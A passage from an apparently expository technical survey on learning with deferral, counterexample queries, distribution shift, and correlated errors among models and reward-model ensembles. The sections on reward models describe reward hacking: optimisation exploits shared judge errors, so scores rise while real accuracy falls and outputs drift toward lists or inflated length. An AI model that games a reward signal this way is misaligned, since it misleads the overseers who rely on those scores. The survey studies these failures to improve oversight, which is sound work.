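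*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) lists simpler approximations, such as giving negative examples a much higher weight or answering "yes" only where a classifier is most confident. In the running example, the second would fail if confidence were measured by distance from the threshold, because the only "yes" answers left would be for doses near 1.

Reliable learning can also be computationally easier than agnostic learning. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014) gave the first evidence of this for fully reliable learning, using the class of rules that take a majority vote over n yes/no features. Its algorithm learns this class in roughly 2^√n time, while no agnostic algorithm known at the time improved substantially on 2ⁿ for arbitrary input distributions. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) gives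 one-sided reliable learners for Gaussian inputs. Their running time is a power of the dimension, with an exponent that depends on the class.

SGR and reliable learning need labels from the whole input distribution, but an ordinary disagreement-based learner stops collecting them. Importance-weighted labels can be used instead if the query probability never reaches zero.

### Estimating ν without learning a rule

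A pointwise-competitive system acts wrongly on at most a fraction ν of inputs, so a low estimate of ν would indicate, before anyone trains a classifier, that mistakes in the agreement region affect few inputs. Blum and Hu's tolerant tester provides such an estimate for unions of up to n intervals.

The method divides the line into many pieces of equal probability, so that a rule with n intervals has an average of about 1/ε intervals per piece. It then picks about 1/ε³ pieces at random and finds how well a union of intervals can fit the labels there. Together these pieces contain about 1/ε⁴ intervals, and agnostic learning takes about 1/ε² labels for each, for a total of about 1/ε⁶ labels. The estimate is within ε of ν with probability 2/3, and repeating the test and taking the median estimate raises that probability.

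Tolerant testing saves nothing for simple classes, because the algorithm runs ordinary agnostic learning when n is at most 8/ε. It is also impractical for small ε, since 1/ε⁶ is 10¹² at ε = 0.01, while auditing a finished system for a 1% error rate takes 299 labels. It is therefore more useful for choosing roughly between very rich classes than for certifying safety.

Another test in the same paper uses fewer labels. It estimates how well a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest input in a pool of data, would do if someone labelled the whole pool. Blum and Hu draw a random input, find its nearest neighbour in the pool, ask for both labels and check whether they match. About 1/ε² pairs are enough to estimate the error to within ε, however large the pool is. *Active Local Learning* (2020) extends error estimation with few labels to Lipschitz functions,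 whose rate of change is bounded, and the number of labels does not depend on the bound.

The nearest-neighbour test can help separate misspecification from noise. In the interval example, a pool of 10,000 doses would produce mismatches only very close to 0.3 and 0.9, so 299 pairs would almost certainly all match. Yet the best threshold still has an error of 10%, so the labels must follow a pattern that thresholds can't express. If the 10% came from careless labellers, neighbouring labels would differ about 18% of the time. The test relies on similar inputs having the same correct label, so it would mislead in Kääriäinen's construction with billions of tiny cells, where neighbours would differ half the time even though every label is correct.

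### Asking people for counterexamples

Finding a rare mistake by random sampling takes many labels. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) shows that if one of the two labels has probability p, a learner that queries fewer than 1/(2p) labels has a constant chance of never seeing it. If doses were harmful only above 0.999, a random audit would need about 3,000 labels to have a 95% chance of including a harmful dose, whereas a doctor who knows that overdoses are dangerous could name one immediately.

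One example is enough to expose a mistake that all surviving hypotheses share. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) shows that in some problems finding a positive example takes only one label, while learning the whole classifier takes on the order of d labels.

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) defines a search query for finding mistakes that all surviving hypotheses share. The learner works with a nested sequence of hypothesis classes, each containing the one before. It submits V, the set of surviving hypotheses from the current class, and receives an input that every member of V gets wrong, together with the correct label, or "nothing" if no such input exists. The correct label is the one given by the best hypothesis in the whole sequence, which may lie in a richer class than the current one.

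The basic algorithm, LARCH, assumes that some class in the sequence contains a perfect hypothesis. It repeats these steps:

1. Make a search query about the hypotheses in the current class that fit all the labels so far.
2. If the reply is a counterexample, add it to the data and move to the smallest class in which some hypothesis fits everything.
3. If the reply is "nothing", stop if the error permitted inside the disagreement region is already at most ε. Otherwise halve that permitted error.
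4. Run CAL on the surviving hypotheses until they meet the permitted error, and return to step 1.

A threshold t is the same rule as the interval [t, 1], so in the running example the sequence can start with thresholds and continue with intervals. Suppose the learner has seen the label "no" at 0.2 and "yes" at 0.4. The surviving thresholds disagree only between those points, a region of mass 0.2. The learner then makes a search query, and a doctor returns the point x = 0.95 with the label "no". No threshold can predict "yes" at 0.4 and "no" at 0.95, so the learner moves to intervals.

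The intervals that fit all three labels start between 0.2 and 0.4 and end between 0.4 and 0.95. They still disagree between 0.2 and 0.4, and now they also disagree between 0.4 and 0.95. The mass of the disagreement region therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.75, and the learner can again query the inputs it had treated as settled. Binary search can locate both ends to within 0.01 with about 11 labels.

The doctor can also correct CAL's bad run, which converged on t = 1. All the surviving thresholds predict "no" at 0.5, so the doctor can reply with 0.5 and the label "yes", which forces the same switch from thresholds to intervals.

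Starting with a small class also keeps θ low. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that once the learner has a positive example, θ for the intervals that contain it is at most 4 under uniform inputs. For unions of k intervals, the counterexamples that made the learner move up to that class keep θ at 4k or less. LARCH makes at most about k + log₂(1/ε) search queries, where k is the position of the perfect hypothesis's class in the sequence, counting from zero. For the running example with ε = 0.01, this is about eight queries.

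Their agnostic versions allow noisy answers to ordinary label queries. The number of labels again includes a factor of 1 + ν²/ε², but ν is now the error of the best hypothesis in the whole sequence. In the running example, adding intervals to the sequence reduces ν from 0.1 to zero. If a search takes as much effort as τ labels, one version searches once after every τ labels. It also moves to a richer class if even the best surviving hypothesis makes too many mistakes on the labels collected so far.

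The guarantees depend on two assumptions about the person who replies. The first is that counterexamples have the right label, which even the agnostic versions require. Beygelzimer and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the person chooses the example and can pick a clear one, such as an unmistakable piece of hate speech that a filter missed. If the label is wrong, every later hypothesis must still fit it, and the learner may move to a richer class unnecessarily.

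The other assumption, that the reply "nothing" is always true, is harder to meet. LARCH treats this reply as proof that the agreement region contains no mistake, but a person who has looked for an hour and found none hasn't proved this. Kaur's measure gives such a search a more realistic value. Suppose a tester would find a mistake 90% of the time in a seriously flawed system and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. A search that finds nothing then divides the odds of a serious flaw by nine. It would take about 4,400 random trials without a failure to shift the odds between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by the same factor. But a designer rarely knows the tester's two success rates, and if they are equal, a search that finds nothing provides no evidence.

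### Experiments on finding confident errors

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, paid online workers to find web pages that fooled either of two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They calculate that if hate speech makes up 0.1% of pages and a classifier misses 5% of it, a person would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss. Querying uncertain cases doesn't find confident errors either, as the earlier example with four clusters showed.

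At first the workers could submit any error, and they mostly sent harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find. The researchers then set a separate task for each type of error and paid up to 50 cents per page, depending on how confident the classifier had been. For comparison, other people checked pages sampled equally from every level of confidence.

| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among workers' submissions |
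|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless, while most errors in the comparison sample were near misses. The workers' cases also seemed to form coherent groups that the classifier had missed completely, like the whole range [0.9, 1] in the running example. Because workers chose what to submit, these percentages do not estimate either classifier's error rate, and an audit is still needed to do so. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) proposes a hybrid method that combines crowdsourcing with multi-armed bandits, algorithms that divide a limited number of trials among options with unknown payoffs.

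In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a program found counterexamples for language models that were inferring regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The program compared each guess with the target pattern and returned strings that the two treated differently. Some replies covered many strings at once, much as a doctor might say "no" to the whole of [0.9, 1]. Compared with standard prompting, the method raised success on the hardest tasks from 3.2% to 38.1% in one collection and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another. The improvement also came from prompting the models to reflect on failed guesses and repair them. The program could find every discrepancy because it had the target pattern, but a person checking a dosing rule has no such complete description to compare it with.

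*Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025) studies a less demanding request, in which the person labels an input and also gives an example with the opposite label. A doctor asked about 0.5 would answer "yes" and might add that 0.95 is a "no", which would expose the shared mistake. The doctor might instead choose 0.1, which every surviving threshold already classifies correctly.

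### Enlarging the class from the start

A designer who suspects that thresholds are too simple can start with a richer hypothesis class. This lowers ν or leaves it unchanged, but it raises the VC dimension and can raise θ. The next table shows ILESS applied to the running example with three hypothesis classes, under the same assumptions.

| Class | d | ν | θ | Deferral after 10,000 labels | Deferral after 100,000 labels | Error when acting |
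|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 13% | 3.8% | 10–12% |
| Single intervals | 2 | 0 | 4 | 15% | 1.7% | 0 |
| One or two intervals | 4 | 0 | unbounded | 100% | 100% | never acts |

Replacing thresholds with intervals removes the mistakes and has little downside. With 100,000 labels, the system even defers less, because statistical bounds are tighter when the best hypothesis makes no errors. Active learning also needs fewer labels. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the earlier agnostic bound falls from about 1,100 labels to about 130, ignoring constants, because the ν²/ε² term disappears.

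If the class allows a second interval, the doctor has to review every dose. For any new input, some hypothesis matches [0.3, 0.9) except for a tiny extra interval or gap around that input, between two labelled points. The surviving hypotheses therefore disagree everywhere. The class contains the intended concept, as the class of single intervals does, but no finite number of random labels will rule out every other hypothesis close to it.

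If ν comes from noise, a richer class may bring no benefit. Suppose c is the threshold t = 0.3 and labellers are wrong one time in ten. Adding intervals to the class leaves ν at 0.1, raises θ from 2 to 3 and roughly doubles the label bound, to about 2,100.

A designer who knows something about the concept can sometimes limit these drawbacks. If every interval and every gap between two intervals must be at least 0.05 wide, θ for the class with one or two intervals falls to 20, and the system can act again once it has enough labels. But if the safe range contains a harmful range narrower than 0.05, no hypothesis in this class can represent it exactly, and the surviving hypotheses may all approve the harmful doses.

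## Trained neural networks and inputs that change after training

The guarantees for A² and for deferral assume that later inputs come from the distribution used in learning. Taylor and colleagues consider this assumption far too strong for general use. Because ν is an error rate averaged over inputs, it changes when some inputs become more common. The disagreement region is fixed once learning stops, but its probability mass can change, and so can θ, which is a ratio of probabilities.

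### When high doses become common

Suppose the dosing system uses the thresholds in [0.2, 0.4], which survive the first round of A². It defers on doses in [0.2, 0.4) and acts on all others. During learning, doses were spread evenly over [0, 1]. Later, half of them are in [0.9, 1] and the rest are spread evenly below 0.9.

| | During learning | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs deferred | 20% | 11% |
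| Share of all inputs on which the system acts wrongly | 10% | 50% |
| Error when acting | 12.5% | 56% |
| Best threshold in H | 0.3 | 1 |
| ν | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The deferral rate is the only one of these figures that the designer can observe without labels. It has improved, since the doctor reviews about half as many doses as before, but the system approves five times as many harmful doses.

The best threshold has also changed, to t = 1. On the later inputs it is wrong only on [0.3, 0.9), which now has a mass of one third, while t = 0.3 has an error of 0.5. But t = 1 had an error of 0.6 in the first round, and A² dropped it then. The earlier limit of ν on wrong actions requires h* to be among the survivors, so it fails for the new distribution, where the system acts wrongly on 50% of inputs and ν is 33%.

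A weaker limit still applies. If no set of inputs becomes more than k times as common, the system acts wrongly on at most a fraction kν of inputs, where ν is the value from before the change. Here, inputs in [0.9, 1] become five times as common, so the limit is 5 × 0.1 = 50%, and the system does act wrongly on 50% of inputs.

For thresholds, θ is at most 2 for any input distribution, but for other classes it can grow when the inputs change. If the designer had used intervals and only 1% of later inputs fell in [0.3, 0.9), θ would rise from 4 to about 100, and a label budget based on the old value could be far too small for retraining.

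A change of inputs is much less dangerous if H contains the intended concept and the labels are correct. The surviving hypotheses are then right wherever they agree, even on rare inputs, so new inputs can make the system defer more often but cannot make it act wrongly.

### Choosing the input with the highest score

Inputs also change when the system chooses them. Suppose it searches for the dose x with the highest score and recommends it. To be cautious, it scores each dose by its distance above the highest surviving threshold, x − 0.4. The search picks x = 1, where every surviving threshold wrongly predicts "yes" by a margin of at least 0.6.

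A partial search has a similar effect. If the system draws n random doses and recommends the one with the highest score, the recommendation is harmful with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 10% for one dose, 65% for ten and 99.5% for fifty. The thresholds stay the same, but a wider search is more likely to include a dose that they all get wrong.

### A few trained networks in place of V

For a large neural network, V would be the set of all networks that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one. No known method can search that set reliably. Practitioners instead train a handful of networks separately (an ensemble), often from different random starting points, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty.

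The proof that h* survives does not apply to an ensemble, which contains only the networks that training produced. If h* is not one of them, the system may act against h*'s prediction, and its rate of wrong actions can exceed ν even when the inputs have not changed.

The handful may also disagree on far fewer inputs than V does. Five thresholds drawn at random from [0.2, 0.4] disagree on a region of mass 0.13 on average, compared with 0.2 for the whole set. The gap can be much larger with more dimensions. In the earlier example with 100 dimensions, the full set of linear separators within 1% of h* disagrees on about a quarter of all inputs, but any five of them disagree on at most 5%.

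Agreement among a few trained networks is weaker evidence than agreement across all of V, even when H contains the intended concept, because five networks can all be wrong about an input on which V as a whole is divided. Disagreement is still a good reason to defer, since when two networks give different yes/no answers, one of them must be wrong.

Zhu extends active learning with deferral to neural networks and proves that algorithms designed for this purpose need a nearly optimal number of labels. The proof does not cover ordinary ensembles. A designer can audit one, but the result applies only to inputs like those in the audit. Otherwise, how often separately trained networks make the same mistakes has to be determined by experiment.

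### Reward models under optimisation

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses by how likely people are to prefer them. Developers use it to choose among responses or to train the language model to produce responses that score higher. In both cases, they are searching for a high score, as in the search for a dose.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles of reward models make this search safer. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained each one five times on the same preference data, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models in each group were about equally accurate on held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models matched human preferences 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When used to pick the best of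 16 responses, however, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time.

Averaging five reward models with different pretraining did help. A larger reward model rated the chosen summaries above the original language model's output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so it could make the same mistakes. A separate language model that was not trained on those data also rated the ensembles higher, though its ratings showed more cases where further training made the responses worse.

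Every member of the ensemble made some of the same mistakes. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, although lists made up only 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, whereas training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but are overconfident far from the training data. Optimisation moves responses away from that data, where all the reward models can make the same extrapolation errors.

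*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on school mathematics problems, with several language models judging its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with further training while the judges' combined score kept rising. This happened because the model had learned faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) treats the members of an ensemble as independent draws from one training process. As the number of members n increases, the result of optimising their average score approaches the result of optimising the process's mean score, and the difference shrinks as 1/√n. Optimising a large ensemble's average therefore comes close to optimising the true reward if the process's mean score equals that reward, but adding members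 does not remove a bias in the training process.

Their analysis also shows why stronger optimisation makes a given bias worse. The ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's score and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the ensemble overrates a response by one point, the error multiplies that response's probability by an extra factor of 2.7 before rescaling when λ is 1, and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

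Averaging judges' scores has limited value even when their errors are only partly shared. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of 0.4, averaging ten judges reduces variance as much as averaging 2.2 independent judges would, and no number of judges can do better than 2.5. This follows from a formula in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026). The paper also proves that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone, including from how much they disagree. If every judge overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as if the response were two points better and the judges had not overrated it. To tell these cases apart, the designer needs outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

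### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the second covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Models picking wrong answers at random would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

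Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. A model that grades others by comparing their answers with its own therefore tends to overrate models less accurate than itself.

With yes/no answers, two models that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often both are wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

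P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

In the running example, the thresholds 0.2 and 0.4 each have an error of 0.2 when doses are uniformly distributed. Both are wrong on [0.9, 1], so their error correlation ρ is 0.375, and half of each threshold's mistakes fall where the two disagree. When half the doses fall in [0.9, 1], ρ rises to 0.78 and only 10% of each threshold's mistakes fall where they disagree. An error correlation measured on one set of inputs may therefore be too low for another.

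In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula to study how pairs of models judged whether the same claims were true, using 15 open-weight models and five datasets. They read each judgement either from the model's text output or from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. When both methods were set to accept the same share of claims, 13.3% of the false claims were accepted by both members of a pair with text outputs, and 9.1% with probes. The probes did better because each was more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs.

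Disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. Pairing models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, this pairing lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate of shared errors was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They gave both models pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", this check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text outputs, depending on the dataset. It misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject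 the true one, because their answers are then consistent. It would therefore miss the error at x = 0.95, where the surviving thresholds all accept "safe" and reject "harmful".

Individual error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more classifiers are all wrong together. Suppose each of three classifiers is wrong on two of four equally common inputs, and each pair shares exactly one mistake. If all the pairs share the same mistake, the three are unanimously wrong on a quarter of inputs. If each pair shares a different mistake, the three are never all wrong on the same input.

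Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that language models failed together more often than their pairwise correlations suggested. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. The models may also have given different wrong answers to some of these problems, in which case a disagreement rule would have deferred.

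### Disagreement as a signal for deferral

Disagreement between models catches many errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how improbable one language model's answer was under a second model, using the probabilities the second model gave to the answer's words. They evaluated this signal by its AUROC, the chance that it is higher for a random wrong answer than for a random correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a broad multiple-choice test, the signal's AUROC averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. For one pair of similar-sized models, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50.

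Comparing a model's predictions with a second model's is useful for finding confident errors, which the first model's own uncertainty does not reveal. The second model can help if it has learned something the first has not. For example, an interval learner with labels from [0.9, 1] would disagree with every surviving threshold in that region. A second model does not always help, and on a trivia test, some models' own uncertainty was the better signal of error.

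*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral directly on medical exam questions in English and Vietnamese. Three copies of a model, each playing a different specialist, answered independently, then read a summary of all three analyses and voted again. The next table shows the effect of acting only on unanimous votes.

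| Model and exam language | Error of first majority vote | Deferred, first votes | Error when acting | Deferred, second votes | Error when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, English | 15.9% | 18.8% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, English | 9.3% | 9.7% | 6.0% | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 33.5% | 44.2% | 20.1% | 16.3% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, Vietnamese | 29.5% | 27.7% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 27.3% |
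| Llama-3.3-70B, Vietnamese | 30.7% | 20.6% | 24.0% | 9.2% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Vietnamese | 52.1% | 59.4% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 46.3% |

Deferring when the first votes were split lowered the error rate in every case and flagged 38% to 72% of the majority's wrong answers. But the copies still all gave the same wrong answer on 5% to 19% of all questions.

Consultation removed much of the useful disagreement. When one copy disagreed with the other two and was right, it switched to their wrong answer 59% to 72% of the time. Dissenting copies that were wrong switched only slightly more often. Nguyen and colleagues simulated votes in which only the wrong dissenting copies switched, and disagreement stayed about as informative as before consultation. They recommend basing deferral on the votes cast before the copies consult each other.

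Choosing more varied models can also help, depending on the voting rule. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two models' replies compress together than apart, which indicates shared structure, and then picked groups of five models whose replies shared little of it. On unrelated benchmarks with a majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the extra disagreement in the varied groups mainly caused them to defer on more questions, and they were no more accurate on those they did answer.

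A trained detector can look for shared errors among the answers that models agree on, but like other trained networks, it usually does worse on unfamiliar data. Gorbett and colleagues trained one on labelled claims that two weaker probes had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on held-out claims from the same dataset and between 0.64 and 0.66 on datasets it had not seen. Within a dataset, the models' more accurate truth probes detected these shared errors better, with an AUROC of 0.90, although they were trained only to tell true claims from false ones.

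### Guarantees that allow the inputs to change

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows new inputs to be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary who knows the system. The learner receives labelled examples from the original distribution, along with the whole batch of new inputs without labels, and it may abstain. If the true rule belongs to a class with bounded VC dimension, the learner makes few mistakes on the new batch and rarely abstains on inputs from the original distribution. It may abstain on many of the new inputs if they are unlike the training examples.

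*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that a learner facing arbitrary inputs needs to be able both to abstain and to see the whole batch of new inputs before answering. Suppose each hypothesis is an interval that labels the points inside it "yes" and all others "no". Every training label is "no", and an adversary takes all the new inputs from one small gap between training points. An interval could fit inside that gap, so the correct answer might be "yes" for all of them or "no" for all of them, and a learner that must answer risks being wrong every time. If it had to decide where to abstain before seeing the batch, it would have to abstain in every gap, which is practically everywhere. Once it has the batch, it can look for an interval that fits the training labels and covers many of the new inputs, and abstain only on those inputs.

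The true rule must belong to the class on the new inputs as well as the old ones. Suppose all the training doses in the running example are below 0.9. The threshold t = 0.3 is then correct on every training dose, so ν is zero and no audit of doses from that range can find a mistake. If half the later doses are above 0.9, every threshold that fits the training labels will label those doses "yes". A learner that considers only thresholds therefore does not abstain and gets them all wrong. A learner that considers intervals would abstain, because the intervals that fit the training data can end anywhere from 0.9 to 1. Goldwasser and colleagues also give agnostic guarantees, but even the best threshold has an error of one third on these later doses.

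In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) have the learner test the new, unlabelled inputs and guarantee low error only if they pass. The test must accept inputs whose distribution has not changed. Their results include the case of linear separators with Gaussian training inputs. If one separator fits the labels both before and after the change, the learner only needs to check that a small fraction of the new inputs fall in the disagreement region, because that separator is among those not yet ruled out.

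The same check would be falsely reassuring in the running example, where the mass of the disagreement region falls from 20% to 11% as the error rises. A test that compared the doses themselves would detect the change, since about ten of every 20 new doses, instead of two, would fall in [0.9, 1]. But if the doses had not changed, any valid test would have to accept them, and the system would keep making its original mistakes.

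The help-seeking learner of Plaut and colleagues also allows inputs to change, provided that the mentor's rule belongs to a class that is learnable online. With arbitrary inputs, online learnability is a stricter condition than finite VC dimension. The class of all thresholds on [0,1] does not meet it, because even if the doctor follows a threshold, an adversary can force the learner to ask every time by always presenting the midpoint of the current disagreement region. A grid of 1,001 thresholds does meet it, because each answer halves the number that remain, and about ten questions are enough to identify the doctor's threshold.

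Their other assumption, that advice about one input also applies to similar inputs, can protect against a shared mistake without relying on H. Suppose the system asks the doctor about any dose more than 0.01 away from every dose already labelled, and otherwise copies the nearest label. It asks about doses in [0.9, 1] as soon as they appear, although every surviving threshold agrees there. It never asks more than 100 questions, and it can be wrong only within 0.01 of 0.3 or 0.9. With five features instead of one, the same spacing along each feature could require about ten billion questions.

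The assumption also fails near 0.9, because a dose of 0.899 works but one of 0.901 does harm. Halving the spacing halves the range of doses at risk, but it doubles the number of questions the doctor may have to answer.
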